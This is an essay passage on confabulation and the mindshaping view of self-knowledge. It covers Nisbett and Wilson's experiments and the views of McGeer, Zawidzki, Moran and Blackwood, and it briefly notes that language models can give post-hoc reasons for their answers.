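# Mindshaping and self-regulation: can confabulated reasons become true?

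## Confabulation and the idea that a made-up reason can become true

Confabulation, in the study of self-knowledge, means giving a sincere but ill-grounded answer to a question about oneself. People confabulate, for example, when they explain a choice by a reason that played no part in it. Psychologists and philosophers have mostly treated such answers as mistakes. Some philosophers, among them Victoria McGeer, Tadeusz Zawidzki and Keith Frankish, hold in different ways that people who describe their own minds are partly committing themselves to fit the description. On their views, a reason that was false when someone first gave it may come to govern what that person does later.

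Nearly everyone in this debate starts with an example from *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), in which the American psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described two studies they had run in shops under the guise of a consumer survey. They asked passers-by to look over four articles of clothing and say which was of the best quality. In one study 378 people judged four different nightgowns, and in the other 52 people judged four identical pairs of nylon stockings. Both times people favoured the articles on the right, and the rightmost stockings beat the leftmost by almost four to one. Nisbett and Wilson found this by accident, after trying and failing to influence the choice by changing how the garments smelled.

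The interviewers then asked people why they had chosen as they had. The shoppers mentioned such things as the knit, the sheerness or the weave. Nobody brought up position. When an interviewer asked outright whether position could have made a difference, virtually everybody said no, usually with a worried glance, as if they had misunderstood the question or were talking to a madman. (Strijbos and de Bruin (2015), in *Self-Interpretation as First-Person Mindshaping*, mention one exception, a student who was taking psychology courses.)

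It is less clear why shoppers favoured the right-hand side. Nisbett and Wilson guessed that shoppers were used to shopping around, so they held off on the garments they saw first, on the left, in favour of those they saw later. Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, explain why that guess casts doubt on Nisbett and Wilson's own reading of the study, developing a reply that Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller published in 1978. Suppose a shopper goes from left to right and prefers each new pair if it is no worse than the last. With four identical pairs, she will always end up preferring the one on the far right. Yet she has been comparing quality, so she is correct when she cites quality and denies that position moved her, since position only settled the order in which she looked. Newell and Shanks compare her to someone who views flats from Monday to Thursday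 and takes Thursday's, which nobody would attribute to an unconscious bias towards Thursdays.

This objection seems right but limited. It supports the answer "quality", and perhaps also "the knit", if the shopper compared the knits and wrongly thought the last one finer. It doesn't help a shopper who thought of the knit only after the interviewer asked, and asking a single question after the choice can't show which kind of shopper is answering. Nisbett and Wilson also conceded that some people may have denied the influence of position to avoid looking foolish. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), an article in the journal *Philosophy*, argues more generally that sceptics about introspection have confused the process of deciding with its psychological causes, and that introspection could be expected to reveal only the process.

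The stocking experiment proves less than its fame suggests, but Nisbett and Wilson ran others. In one, 81 students memorised pairs of words, some of which the experimenters had picked to nudge later answers. Students who had learned "ocean–moon", for example, were expected to be more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. All eight of the chosen pairs raised the rate of target answers, on average from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason. They said instead that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mothers used it, or that they liked the box. Here the students' reasons can't be defended by appealing to a left-to-right comparison. But going by these rates, about half of the target answers would have come without any nudge, so some of the students who credited their mothers were presumably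 right.

Nisbett and Wilson proposed that when people are asked what caused their responses, they judge what would plausibly cause a response of that kind, using shared ideas about why people do things, rather than remembering what went on in their minds. On this account, someone who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the guests has mostly asked himself why people enjoy parties. If that is right, a stranger who knows the same shared ideas should be able to explain his enjoyment as accurately as he can.

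Nisbett and a colleague, Nancy Bellows, tested this. They gave women the file of an applicant for a counselling job at a crisis centre. They varied four details, such as whether the applicant had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, and whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers rated the applicant on four qualities and reported how much each factor had influenced each rating. Other women, who never saw the file, guessed how such factors would influence such ratings. For intelligence, where the culture has firm ideas about what ought to count, the readers' reports correlated 0.94 with the true effects, and the outsiders' guesses 0.98. The readers' correlations were much lower for how much they liked the applicant (−0.31), her sympathy for clients (0.14) and her flexibility (0.11). The outsiders did about as badly on these three, and their guesses closely matched the readers'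 reports whether or not those reports were accurate.

Researchers disagree about how far such results generalise. Newell and Shanks cite later experiments in which people explained their own responses better than observers did. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) reports five studies with 1,144 participants, in which people choosing between homes or films could often report accurately what had influenced their choices, though individuals' accuracy ranged from near perfect to worse than chance.

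### What counts as confabulation

Hirstein's (2009) *Introduction* to a collection on confabulation traces the word to the German neurologists Bonhoeffer, Pick and Wernicke, who used it in the early 1900s for the false memories that patients with severe amnesia reported. For example, a man who retired twenty years ago might tell a doctor that he spent yesterday at the office doing the year-end inventory. Later writers extended the term to patients who deny that they are paralysed or blind, then to healthy people explaining their own behaviour, and they have never agreed on a definition.

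*Confabulation and delusion*, Coltheart and Turner's chapter in the same collection, gives a serviceable definition of confabulation, which Strijbos and de Bruin also adopt. A person confabulates when they answer a question about themselves, typically why they did or believe something, without knowing the answer or having access to it. They could have said "I don't know", and they do not intend to deceive anyone.

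Under this definition, a confabulated answer can be true. Hirstein explains why the definition should allow this, using the case of an amnesic patient who names the wrong day of the week four times running and then correctly says that it is Tuesday. The patient is still confabulating and is right only by luck. A confabulated answer is faulty because of how the speaker arrived at it. If confabulations had to be false, the idea that a made-up reason can become true would look like a contradiction. A speaker can give an answer without any basis, and the same words can be true when the speaker repeats them a year later.

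### The threat to first-person authority

When the shoppers explained themselves, they were making self-ascriptions, which means saying or thinking that one has a certain belief, desire, preference or reason. Strijbos and de Bruin give the example of someone in a rabbit costume who explains that he believed this was going to be a costume party. He was wrong about the party, but normally nobody would tell him he was wrong about having believed it. Except in cases such as obvious self-deception, other people normally accept a person's word about his own mind in a way that they don't accept his word about the party or anyone else's mind. Philosophers call this standing first-person authority.

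Experiments like Nisbett and Wilson's appear to threaten people's authority about their own minds. The usual argument is that we accept people's word about their minds because they are better placed than anyone else to know them. But when asked why they chose or judged as they did, people often work out a plausible answer, much as a bystander would, and mistake this for remembering. They can't tell from the inside which of their answers came about this way. So if people confabulate a great deal in ordinary life, their word about their own reasons deserves about as much credit as a bystander's guess.

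The inference is narrower than people sometimes suppose, because it concerns only explanations. A shopper may know perfectly well that she prefers the rightmost pair and still be very bad at explaining why. Keeling (2018), in *Confabulation and rational obligations for self-knowledge*, observes that even philosophers who grant people privileged access to some facts about their minds tend to doubt that it extends to the causes of their attitudes.

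Strijbos and de Bruin question something else in it, the assumption that a self-ascription has only one job, which is to report a state that was already there before anyone asked. On that assumption the one way for a self-ascription to fail is to misdescribe the past. They set beside it the thought that a self-ascription also looks forward, and that we judge it partly by whether the speaker lives up to it. (McGeer and Zawidzki have built a general theory on this thought, in which ascribing mental states to people serves largely to shape them.)

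Their example is a parent who concludes, after honest reflection, that time with the children is more important than a promotion, but keeps working late. When the spouse objects, the parent reflects again and announces the same conclusion. Eventually the spouse stops listening. Each announcement may have accurately described what the parent judged at the time, but the parent has lost the right to be believed by continuing to work long hours.

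So a speaker's conduct can take away their first-person authority even when their report was accurate. It is harder to say whether conduct can also give them that authority when their report was inaccurate, and the answer depends on exactly what they claimed.

### Two claims in one sentence

A shopper who says "I like this pair for its knit" may mean that the knit caused her to pick the pair a moment ago. If this backward-looking claim is false, nothing she does later can make it true, because whatever caused her choice has already happened. Even if she buys only finely knitted stockings for the next twenty years, the knit still did not cause her choice that afternoon.

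She may also mean that the knit is a reason she acts on, one that counts with her when she buys stockings. This is a forward-looking claim about how she is disposed to choose, and dispositions change. Perhaps it was false when she said it, because she had never thought about knitting. If she then starts to examine the knit and to pass over the coarser pairs, it becomes true of her from then on, though this doesn't make her account of the first purchase any more accurate. Strijbos and de Bruin imagine a shopper of this kind and argue that she earns authority over her stated preference.

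Buying the finest knit isn't enough to make her stated reason true, either. Suppose her local shop happens to put its finest knits on the right, and she goes on picking from the right as she always did. Her purchases would fit her stated reason, but the reason would still play no part in her choices. For the forward-looking claim to be true, her choice has to depend on the knit, so that she would reach to the left if the finer pair were there. Anyone who wants to show that a confabulated reason has come to govern someone's conduct has to rule out this kind of coincidence.

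People easily confuse the two claims because the same words can express both, and because the reasons they invent are ones a person could go on to act on. Keeling distinguishes motivating reasons, the considerations for which somebody holds an attitude, from merely causal explanations. "The forecaster said so" gives a motivating reason for expecting rain, whereas "I tend to trust authority figures" gives a merely causal explanation, even if it is correct. She notes that people who confabulate about their attitudes tend to come up with motivating reasons. She thinks they do so because they want to have met a rational obligation to know the reasons for which they hold their attitudes. In her view, embarrassment can't fully explain this, since people in one set of experiments wrote down such reasons even after the experimenters had assured them that nobody would read them.

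A shopper can adopt the knit as a reason for her choice, and can then be inconsistent if she later ignores it. She can hardly adopt an item's position as a reason in the same way, and Nisbett and Wilson remark that people who knew about a position effect would try to overcome it. So if position did decide her choice, she could live up to her false explanation, but would want to be rid of the real influence.

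The evidence from the shop bears directly on the backward-looking claim, subject to the objections of Newell and Shanks. It does not test the forward-looking claim, because Nisbett and Wilson questioned each passer-by about a single choice, and their design could not show what anyone bought the following month. This lack of evidence does not support that claim, and quite possibly most of the people who praised the weave never thought about it again. Testing whether a stated reason changes later choices requires following up with the same people after they have explained themselves.

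Similar questions arise for language models, AI systems that produce text by predicting how a passage continues. They too can give a reason for an answer after giving it, and that reason may have played no part in producing the answer. (Some writers also use "confabulation" for the facts these models invent about the world, which is a separate matter.) A model's output depends on its context, the text it is currently processing, and on its weights, the stored numbers that determine how it responds in every conversation. A stated reason might therefore influence the model's later outputs by remaining in the context, or by entering the text developers use for fine-tuning, which is further training that changes the weights.

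## McGeer and Zawidzki on ascribing mental states as a way of shaping them

Whether the shopper's praise of the knit could become true of her depends partly on what people are doing when they ascribe mental states to themselves or others. In *Mind-making practices*, McGeer (2015) argues against what she calls the standard view, held by most philosophers and psychologists, that people are trying to find out what is already there.

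Philosophers call the everyday skill of explaining what people do by their beliefs, desires and other mental states "folk psychology". For example, we might say that Dr Jones darted into her office because she did not want to talk to a scheming colleague. On the standard view this skill is mindreading, which means working out which mental states someone already has in order to explain or predict their behaviour. Supporters of this view disagree about how people do it. According to theory theory, people have an informal theory of how mental states cause behaviour and apply it much as a scientist would. According to simulation theory, people use their own minds as models. They imagine being in Dr Jones's position, notice what they would want to do, and assume that she wants the same.

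McGeer accepts that people are good at ascribing mental states. She cites a 1944 study in which Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed viewers an animated film of two triangles and a circle moving in and around a rectangle. The viewers found it natural to explain the movements by what the shapes were thinking and feeling, and their explanations agreed surprisingly well. On McGeer's regulative view, the main point of this skill is to form and regulate minds in line with shared norms, not to detect mental states. People can read one another fairly well because they have all learned to think and act in ways that the norms make readable.

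One of her reasons is the way people treat hypocrites. When a man preaches thrift and spends wildly, people get angry with him, ask how he can say such things, and expect him to do better. Someone who only wanted to predict him could just conclude that he doesn't really believe in thrift. A defender of the standard view can reply that people want more than predictions, and that they have to detect the hypocrisy before they can object to it. That seems fair, so blame by itself can't show whether reading or regulating comes first. But the defender still has no account of how objecting helps people understand each other, and McGeer does.

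### The chess model

Suppose someone who knows nothing about chess wants to play it reasonably well. She must first learn the basic rules, such as what counts as a move or a win, and a friend can tell her these. She must then learn to think strategically. This takes a lot of practice and a lot of correction from other players, because no one can just tell her how to do it. She learns to recognise patterns on the board and to expect certain replies. Her skill continues to grow gradually long after she can recite every rule.

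As she improves, she also gets better at understanding other players. She sees the threat in an opponent's move without reasoning her way to it, and the opponent sees the threats in hers the same way. McGeer calls this a practice-dependent gain, since each can read the other only because both keep to the same rules and strategies. Either of them can therefore spoil it by departing from those rules and strategies. If her opponent slides a bishop along a row, she thinks that one of them has made a mistake and ought to correct it, rather than trying to work out what private rules he might be following. They may have to argue about who is wrong.

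McGeer draws three lessons from this. The regulative lesson is that a chess player mainly needs to be able to shape her own thought and action as the game requires, and that her knowledge of other players comes with this ability. The corrigibility lesson is that she needs some minimum ability to play unaided but, more importantly, a readiness to learn from others' corrections and to correct them in turn. The social infrastructure lesson is that even a good player still depends on others, whose comments keep her up to standard and push her to improve.

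McGeer thinks all three also hold for having a mind that others can understand. Instead of the rules of chess, there are norms about what to believe given the evidence, what to want given one's own and other people's needs, and what to do given those beliefs and desires. Someone who believes that it is pouring outside, wants to stay dry and leaves her umbrella at home has made the equivalent of an illegal move, and her friends will ask her about it. Other norms, which vary more between cultures, govern when to feel an emotion and how to show it. Looking someone in the eye can express respect, disrespect, honesty or sexual interest, depending on who does it, where and for how long.

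McGeer considers two objections to the comparison. Children have to learn chess, whereas human beings seem to be rational by nature. And people can understand squirrels, which have never learned any norms. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, she answers that any animal flexible enough to survive must roughly believe what its senses give it reason to believe and pursue what it needs, so an observer can predict it by asking what it ought to do. But the squirrel only complies with the norms of rationality, while people can also put them into words, argue about them and correct themselves by them. Her example is the difference between a desire and a value, which in her view is just a desire that a person thinks she ought to have and tries to live by.

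If people understand each other through shared norms, they should understand each other poorly where the norms differ, and McGeer thinks they do. For example, visitors misunderstand gestures in cultures far from their own. Researchers have written a lot about autistic people's difficulty in understanding others, but they seldom mention that others have just as much difficulty understanding autistic people. McGeer argues that the standard view can't easily explain why the difficulty is mutual, since someone with a good theory of minds should be able to apply it to an autistic person too.

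This counts against theory theory more than simulation theory. If people understand others by imagining themselves in their place, two people with very different minds will understand each other badly. The same problem affects newer evidence in *Mindshaping* (Apperly and Fernández Castro, 2026), a set of symposium abstracts. The psychologist Ian Apperly reasoned that if people learn different expectations and norms, they should find those who resemble them easier to read, and the best readers should be those who can adapt to people more and less like themselves. He reports that results from 2,500 adolescents and adults on a new task support both predictions. But a simulation theorist would also expect people to find those who resemble them easier to read. To favour the regulative view, researchers would have to show that sharing norms helps people read one another even when they differ in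 other ways.

### McGeer's agency model of self-knowledge

McGeer began applying this way of thinking to self-knowledge in a 1996 paper and developed it in *The Moral Development of First-Person Authority* (2007). There she argues against the idea that people have authority about their own minds because they have a specially good view of them, through an inner sense like the one that tells them where their limbs are. She borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher Richard Moran about a woman who knows everything that goes on in her mind with perfect accuracy but has no influence over any of it. The woman relates to her own mind as a telepath might relate to a stranger's. Nothing is wrong with a telepath who can't change the stranger's mind, but something is badly wrong with the woman, because she isn't the one making up her mind. However accurate her reports were, she would lack what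 we respect in people who know their own minds.

McGeer offers her "agency model" instead. Suppose a colleague asks whether you believe a bridge is safe. You will probably think about the bridge and what someone with your evidence ought to believe, rather than search your mind for a belief. (Philosophers call this transparency, since a question about your belief becomes a question about the bridge.) When you then say "I believe it's safe", you commit yourself to being as you describe. If you later refuse to cross the bridge, your colleague is entitled to ask why.

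You know what you believe because you are the one who settled it. McGeer calls this "maker's knowledge" and contrasts it with the knowledge of an accurate observer. A cook knows there is salt in the soup because she put it there. If she says there is salt in it and a guest finds that there isn't, she can also make her statement true by adding some.

People mostly live up to what they have said without paying much attention. McGeer suggests that they learn to use their own self-ascriptions as resolutions or reminders, which strengthen the tendencies that fit them and weaken those that don't. This part of her theory matters most for confabulation because it explains how a self-ascription could help bring about the state it describes.

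Of course, people's words and conduct often come apart. The parent who puts the children first but keeps working late has several ways of responding when the spouse objects. McGeer lists retractions, apologies, explanations, excuses and changes of behaviour. The parent might admit that the promotion matters more after all, or say sorry, or explain that the firm will close unless it finishes this job, or plead a cancelled train. The parent might also start coming home at five. All of these can be legitimate, and a person with first-person authority knows which of them the situation calls for. (Some writers call changing one's conduct to fit one's words upward self-regulation, and the reverse downward.)

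A mismatch alone therefore doesn't deprive people of their authority. McGeer rests authority on a continuing disposition to understand shared norms and live up to them, even after failing. She considers it a merit of her view that a competent person can be wrong about herself quite often and still deserve to be listened to. She would say that the spouse who stops listening has noticed that the parent makes the same announcement each time and neither withdraws it nor acts on it.

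McGeer says explicitly that the remedy for a false self-ascription is to adjust one's thought and behaviour, not to track one's inner states more accurately. An ill-grounded answer could therefore become true. But her model fits beliefs, desires and intentions, which a person can still be forming while she answers. When the interviewer asks the shopper why she chose those stockings, she has already chosen. If she responds by considering what attitudes she ought to have towards stockings, she will come up with a good reason for choosing a pair, such as the knit, whether or not it had anything to do with her choice. The procedure that gives her authority over what she now values is therefore also likely to make her confabulate about what she just did.

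The answer can still bind her. Andrews (2015), in *The Folk Psychological Spiral*, describes arriving late at a meeting where her irritated colleagues have been waiting. If she blames the traffic, she has acknowledged that the roads are usually busy at that hour, and her colleagues will expect her to allow for it in future, so the excuse works only once in a while. If she says instead that she stopped for a coffee and a croissant because she thought they wouldn't need her for the first few items, and they tell her that they did, she can't use that explanation again either. Andrews calls the process a spiral because each explanation changes what people expect next and gives them something new to ask about if she disappoints them. She doesn't draw the implication for confabulated reasons, which is that her colleagues' expectation comes from her having blamed the traffic, so they would have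 it even if the road had been empty and she had made the excuse up.

The philosopher Víctor Fernández Castro makes a related distinction in the symposium abstracts. He holds that ascriptions look backward, to justify what someone has done, and forward, to prescribe how they should act from now on. The backward-looking function differs from the causal claim that the stocking experiment put in doubt, because a reason can justify a choice without having caused it.

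### Moran, and whether deliberating is enough

Moran, in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001), agrees with McGeer that first-person authority comes from making up one's mind rather than observing it. He says that what a person believes is "his business", and that in declaring it he is not testifying as an expert about psychological facts. For Moran, authority attaches to avowals, which are declarations of belief that people reach by thinking about the question itself. He and McGeer disagree about whether anything more has to happen after the avowal.

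Moran thinks that, at least when all goes well, a person whose reasons have led her to a conclusion already believes it and needn't take any further step to acquire the belief. People can also produce beliefs and desires in themselves through training, drugs, the help of friends or situations that will force a response. But Moran regards such attitudes as self-inflicted. Someone who produces them is managing herself as she might manage somebody else, and to that extent she is alienated from her own mind. On this account, the parent who keeps working late should go back over the reasons for putting the children first, and might ask the spouse to help argue the case. If the parent instead asked a colleague to switch off the office lights at five, that would be a form of self-control but would express no authority over the parent's own mind.

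McGeer replies that coming to a conclusion and having a belief are different things. A person reaches a conclusion at a particular moment, whereas a belief is a complex disposition to think, speak, feel and act in many ways, and it may take work to get from the conclusion to the belief. Her example is a trainee pilot who knows that in some flying conditions her bodily sense of where she is can badly mislead her, and that she should trust her instruments. The pilot also knows that under stress she may go by her bodily sense anyway, so she arranges for warning buzzers, an attentive co-pilot or an air-traffic controller to remind her. Thinking further about the reasons would not help her much, because she already accepts them.

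De Bruin (2016), in *First-person Folk Psychology*, makes the same point with a smoker who has decided to stop and keeps lapsing. After each lapse, he goes over the arguments and concludes again that he should stop. His partner tells him there is nothing wrong with his conclusion, and that he ought to look at what triggers his smoking, such as stress and the company of other smokers, and ask his friends not to give him cigarettes. De Bruin thinks Moran would have to call this bad advice.

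McGeer also uses two characters from George Eliot's novel *Middlemarch*. The vicar, Farebrother, loves Mary Garth but has promised to help the feckless young Fred Vincy win her. When Fred takes up gambling again, Farebrother is tempted to let him ruin his chances. Instead, he tells Fred about the temptation, partly to make it harder for himself to give in. This is the sort of indirect technique that Moran distrusts, but McGeer thinks most readers will admire Farebrother for it. The banker Bulstrode needs no such techniques. He is convinced that God has chosen him for special service, and he does whatever he concludes that service requires. He reasons himself into handling stolen goods, cheating people and letting an enemy die, and hardly suspects himself of hypocrisy.

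Fictional examples can't show how common either type is, but they do show that a person can have authority over his mind while relying on props, and that deliberation can take effect smoothly in someone who is deeply self-deceived. Bulstrode is a problem for McGeer as well, since he too brings his words and deeds into line, but by adjusting the reasons until they permit what he already wants. Like the shopper whose local shop happens to keep its finest knits on the right, he acts in ways that fit his stated reason although that reason doesn't move him. McGeer's remedy is for people to learn to see themselves as they see others, as subject to influences that they can't detect from the inside. She admits that this has a drawback, since someone who dwells on his own weaknesses may lose the nerve to resolve on anything, as Farebrother sometimes does.

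### Zawidzki's mindshaping hypothesis

Tadeusz Zawidzki reached a similar view by asking how humans became so good at cooperating. No other primate can coordinate with strangers on long, complicated projects. The orthodox explanation is that humans are much better mindreaders. In *What Is Mindshaping?*, Zawidzki (2026) objects that this explanation makes mindreading far too hard. What a person does depends on a whole network of beliefs and desires, so any amount of observed behaviour is compatible with infinitely many combinations of thoughts. The same object may frighten one person and leave another indifferent because they know different things about it. Zawidzki calls this the holism problem, and he thinks that neither theory theorists nor simulation theorists can solve it.

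Instead, he proposes that people make each other easier to interpret. If everyone in a community has learned to find the same facts relevant and the same outcomes desirable, an interpreter can ignore most of the possibilities that the evidence leaves open. Zawidzki calls the process that produces this similarity mindshaping, and he thinks it starts at birth and continues throughout life.

The philosopher Matteo Mameli introduced the word "mindshaping" in 2001. According to Cognition and Culture's *Could mindshaping be the bedrock of human social cognition?*, Mameli applied it to many species and included unintended effects of one animal's behaviour on another's mind. He was also interested in how human mindreading shapes minds. Zawidzki uses the word for mechanisms that evolution selected because they let one individual's action make another match it in some relevant respect. So two people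 who both shiver in the cold have not shaped each other, though they behave alike. A child who opens a box by copying an adult's every move, including the pointless ones, is a clear case of mindshaping.

Zawidzki names several mechanisms of mindshaping. People imitate one another in fine detail, adults deliberately teach children, and people learn, follow and enforce norms. People also constitute themselves through narratives, by coming to live in accordance with a story about who they are. In his 2013 book *Mindshaping*, Zawidzki argues that without these practices humans would have no sophisticated language, cooperation or mindreading. Sophisticated mindreading, in his sense, goes beyond noticing where somebody is looking to working out the beliefs and desires behind their behaviour. The holism problem threatens this kind of mindreading because many different combinations of beliefs and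 desires could lie behind the same behaviour.

Zawidzki claims that mindshaping came first in evolution. A reviewer of his book for Metapsychology quotes him as saying that human development in childhood is "not directly relevant" to his argument. Evidence that very young children track other people's beliefs before they have learned many norms would therefore not refute him. But an evolutionary claim like this is also hard to test, since nobody can observe the ancestors in whom mindshaping is supposed to have come first.

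Zawidzki also goes further than McGeer by disputing, as she notes of his 2008 paper *The function of folk psychology*, whether people are really so good at explaining and predicting one another by ascribing mental states. She thinks theorists have made too much of this ability, but she doesn't deny that people have it. In *Enculturating folk-psychologists*, she claims that successful mindreading is largely a consequence of successful mindshaping.

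Ascribing mental states to people can also shape them, sometimes against their interests. A review of Zawidzki's *Mindshaping* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews includes an example from Mameli. Adults with fixed expectations about young girls' emotions may forbid them toys "designed for boys" and exclude them from boyish activities. The girls' different experiences can then affect how they understand themselves, and they may come to behave as the adults expected. An ascription that had little or no basis at first has helped to make itself true, through how other people treated the girls and not through any commitment the girls undertook. Fernández Castro concludes from such cases that people can and should contest the norms that come with a label, and he quotes McGeer's remark that "mindshaping is inescapable, social injustice is not".

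### From shaping others to shaping oneself

Zawidzki thinks people also shape themselves by regulating their own behaviour to fit social roles that make them easy for their communities to interpret. Zawidzki and Tison (2025), in *The Routledge Handbook of Mindshaping*, count narrative self-constitution among the practices that turn people into expert coordinators, alongside imitation, teaching and thinking in terms of norms.

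Zawidzki (2018), in *Self-interpretation as software*, uses this idea to explain a puzzle. Evolution, learning and culture tend to weed out false beliefs that matter to action, such as those about where to find food or whom to trust, because people who hold them fare worse. Yet decades of research suggest that many of people's ideas about themselves are both false and very persistent. Zawidzki argues that we should assess these self-conceptions as we assess software, by the benefits and drawbacks of what they get people to do. Dennett had already described some ideas as tools for improving one's own thinking, but Zawidzki sees self-conceptions as tools for interacting with others.

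This would explain why people go on confabulating, but it doesn't imply that their confabulations become true. A manager might believe that she weighs all the evidence before every decision when she usually decides in the first minute. This belief may make her behave more consistently, and her staff may find her easier to work with, but the belief is still false. Zawidzki's argument shows at most that a self-conception can be worth having even if it never comes true.

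De Bruin asks whether shaping oneself is the same kind of activity as shaping others. He identifies three assumptions that mindshaping theorists generally share. They think ascribing mental states serves mainly to regulate behaviour, that people do it while interacting rather than while observing from a distance, and that it depends more on shared practices than on individual abilities. He asks which account of self-ascription fits these assumptions.

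Peter Carruthers clearly doesn't fit, because he holds that people know their own minds through the same mindreading ability they use on others, only with more information, such as their inner speech and bodily sensations. Moran fits better, because he regards self-ascription as something people do, but he confines it to conscious deliberation, which nobody can carry out for anyone else. McGeer fits best, because self-regulation in her account covers habits and the body as well as conscious beliefs, and depends on other people, like the smoker's partner, to notice mismatches and help correct them.

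McGeer's account still departs from mindshaping as its supporters usually describe it, because a self-regulating person must sometimes observe herself. The smoker, for example, has to find out what makes him smoke. De Bruin counts this as a strength and points out that people also often just watch others and try to work out what they are thinking. He also doubts that self-regulation only serves social coordination. Sometimes people need the courage to think for themselves and criticise what others expect of them, so he thinks an avowal can sometimes stand on its own. In his view, people understand themselves differently from how they understand others because they can make up their own minds and control their own behaviour.

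If de Bruin is right that shaping oneself involves reading oneself, confabulation makes self-shaping harder, because someone with a made-up explanation of her conduct will often try to change the wrong things. For example, a smoker who tells himself that he smokes because he enjoys the taste may switch to a brand he dislikes and go on smoking with his friends. Other people may see the pattern he misses, but then they have to do the reading for him.

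### The objection that shaping needs reading

Critics have made a more general version of this point against the whole approach. A parent seems to need some idea of what a child already believes in order to teach the child, and correcting a friend's reasoning requires knowing how he reasons. Peters (2019), in *The complementarity of mindshaping and mindreading*, argues that McGeer and Zawidzki underestimate how much people need to find out about each other's mental states in order to shape them. He finds that three common motivations for giving mindshaping priority don't support it sufficiently. He concludes that neither activity is primary, because people need to read minds to shape them well and can read them well only because others have shaped them.

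In *Mindshaping and the intentional control of the mind*, Tillmann Vierkant and Andreas Paraskevaides make a parallel claim about the self. They accept that people can regulate themselves through the stories they tell about themselves, and consider this a very powerful kind of control. But they insist that someone who intentionally tries to control her own mind needs a theoretical understanding of mental states.

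Zawidzki thinks the main challenge to his hypothesis is to explain how people could shape each other to meet each other's expectations if they could not already read minds reliably. He calls this problem bootstrapping. One possible answer is that the simplest forms of shaping require very little mindreading. A chess teacher can see that a beginner has moved a bishop wrongly without knowing anything about her plans, and a child can copy an action without thinking about the adult's beliefs. But researchers disagree about whether even this is possible. At the symposium that Apperly and Fernández Castro addressed, the developmental psychologist Ildikó Király asked whether children's imitation and learning from teachers can support flexible cooperation without even a simple form of mindreading.

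McGeer's answer about the squirrel may help here, though she did not offer it for this purpose. If people can predict any flexible animal by asking what it ought to do, given its needs and surroundings, then early humans could have roughly predicted one another before they had elaborate norms. They could then have used this ability to teach and correct each other, which would have made them easier to predict. This seems a plausible way out of the difficulty, but it means accepting much of Peters's view, because some mindreading comes before most of the mindshaping.

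If Peters is right, Zawidzki's claim about the evolutionary order is in some doubt. The claim that self-ascriptions commit people, and can change what they do, could hold even if mindreading came first. But Peters's argument adds a condition to it, since people can hold someone to what she has said of herself only if they can tell whether she is living up to it. In simple cases they need only watch what she does, as the spouse does when the parent comes home at nine. But to tell a parent who doesn't care from one who can't afford to lose the job, the spouse has to understand why the parent keeps coming home late, and that takes mindreading.

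### An expressivist rival

Some philosophers accept that people don't know their beliefs by inner observation, but think their authority about those beliefs can be explained without anything like regulation. Blackwood (2020), in *Expressivism, self-knowledge, and rational agency*, defends a view he takes from Wittgenstein. A child who has hurt herself first cries, and later learns to say "That hurts!" instead. Nobody asks her for evidence, because the words express the pain just as the cry did. Blackwood thinks "I believe it's raining" works the same way. It expresses the belief that it is raining, which is the very belief it ascribes to the speaker. So if the speaker is sincere, meaning that she has the belief she expresses, what she says about herself must be true, even though she hasn't had to discover or regulate anything.

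Blackwood attacks the "regulative model", his name for a family of views that he finds in Sydney Shoemaker, Tyler Burge and Moran, and not for McGeer's view. On these views, rational people keep their beliefs in order by making further judgements about them. Blackwood has two main objections. First, the further judgements seem to do nothing. Suppose a woman finds a hole in a bag of rice and droppings on the shelf, and concludes that she has a mouse. If she also judges that this evidence justifies her belief, the extra judgement seems to have no effect, because the evidence has already convinced her. Blackwood borrows David Owens's description of such judgements as "an idle wheel". Second, if people need judgements about their beliefs to keep those beliefs rational, something must keep the judgements rational too. Either the judgements need a third level of judgement, and then a fourth, or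 they can be rational without supervision, in which case the original beliefs could have been as well.

Neither objection weakens McGeer's account much. She also holds that people express their beliefs directly when they report them, without scanning their minds, and she describes her account of self-report as close to expressivism. On her account, regulation mostly happens after a person has made up her mind. The pilot's buzzer gives her no new reason to trust the instruments, but it is not idle, because it keeps her flying by them when she feels inclined not to. McGeer's account does not need an endless series of higher judgements either, since much of the correction comes from other people.

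Blackwood also uses an idea from Donald Davidson that bears on the holism problem. Davidson argued that we can interpret people only by assuming that they are largely rational by our own standards, and that a creature too far from those standards would not count as having beliefs. If so, rationality is part of having a mind from the start, and nobody has to impose it. The assumption gives interpreters another starting point that doesn't depend on mindshaping. But it isn't enough to identify someone's mental states, because a person who fears an object and a person who ignores it may be equally rational. To tell which is which, an interpreter must know what each of them knows or cares about, and Zawidzki can still say that shared upbringing makes this easier to guess.

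Expressivists have more trouble with the shopper. She is not lying when she says that she likes the stockings for their knit, but if she had never thought about the knit until the interviewer asked, she had no such preference to express. By Blackwood's definition she was therefore not sincere, which is odd because she meant what she said. He allows for exceptions such as self-deception, and hers could be one. But he would then have to treat her answer as a failed attempt at expression, and if she later came to care about knits, her earlier answer would have played no part in that change.

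Blackwood compares self-ascriptions with promises. Someone who says "I promise" has thereby promised, and he needs no special insight into himself to get it right. But promising also puts him under an obligation that he can fail to meet, and McGeer's account rests on this part of the comparison. McGeer can say that the shopper took on a commitment when she praised the knit, and that having praised it may be part of why she examines the knit next time. If so, shoppers who gave the reason should go on to examine knits more often than similar shoppers whom nobody asked.

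## Frankish and Velleman on why people act in line with what they say of themselves

If shoppers who praised the knit did examine knits more often afterwards, something in their minds must have connected the remark with the later behaviour. McGeer compares self-ascriptions to resolutions and reminders, but people often ignore their own resolutions, so it would help to know why some of them work. The philosophers Keith Frankish and David Velleman propose different motives. Frankish thinks people want to keep their commitments, while Velleman thinks they want their own behaviour to make sense to them.

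### Frankish's two levels of mind

In *Mind and Supermind* (2004), Frankish argues that the word "belief" covers two kinds of mental state. Some beliefs are non-conscious and come in degrees, and people acquire them without trying and without needing language. A driver who slows down near a school may be slightly more confident than usual that someone will run out, though she hasn't consciously thought about it. Other beliefs are conscious and all-or-nothing, and people can form them deliberately, often by putting them into words. After checking a timetable, the driver may conclude that the last train leaves at 10.40 and plan her evening around it.

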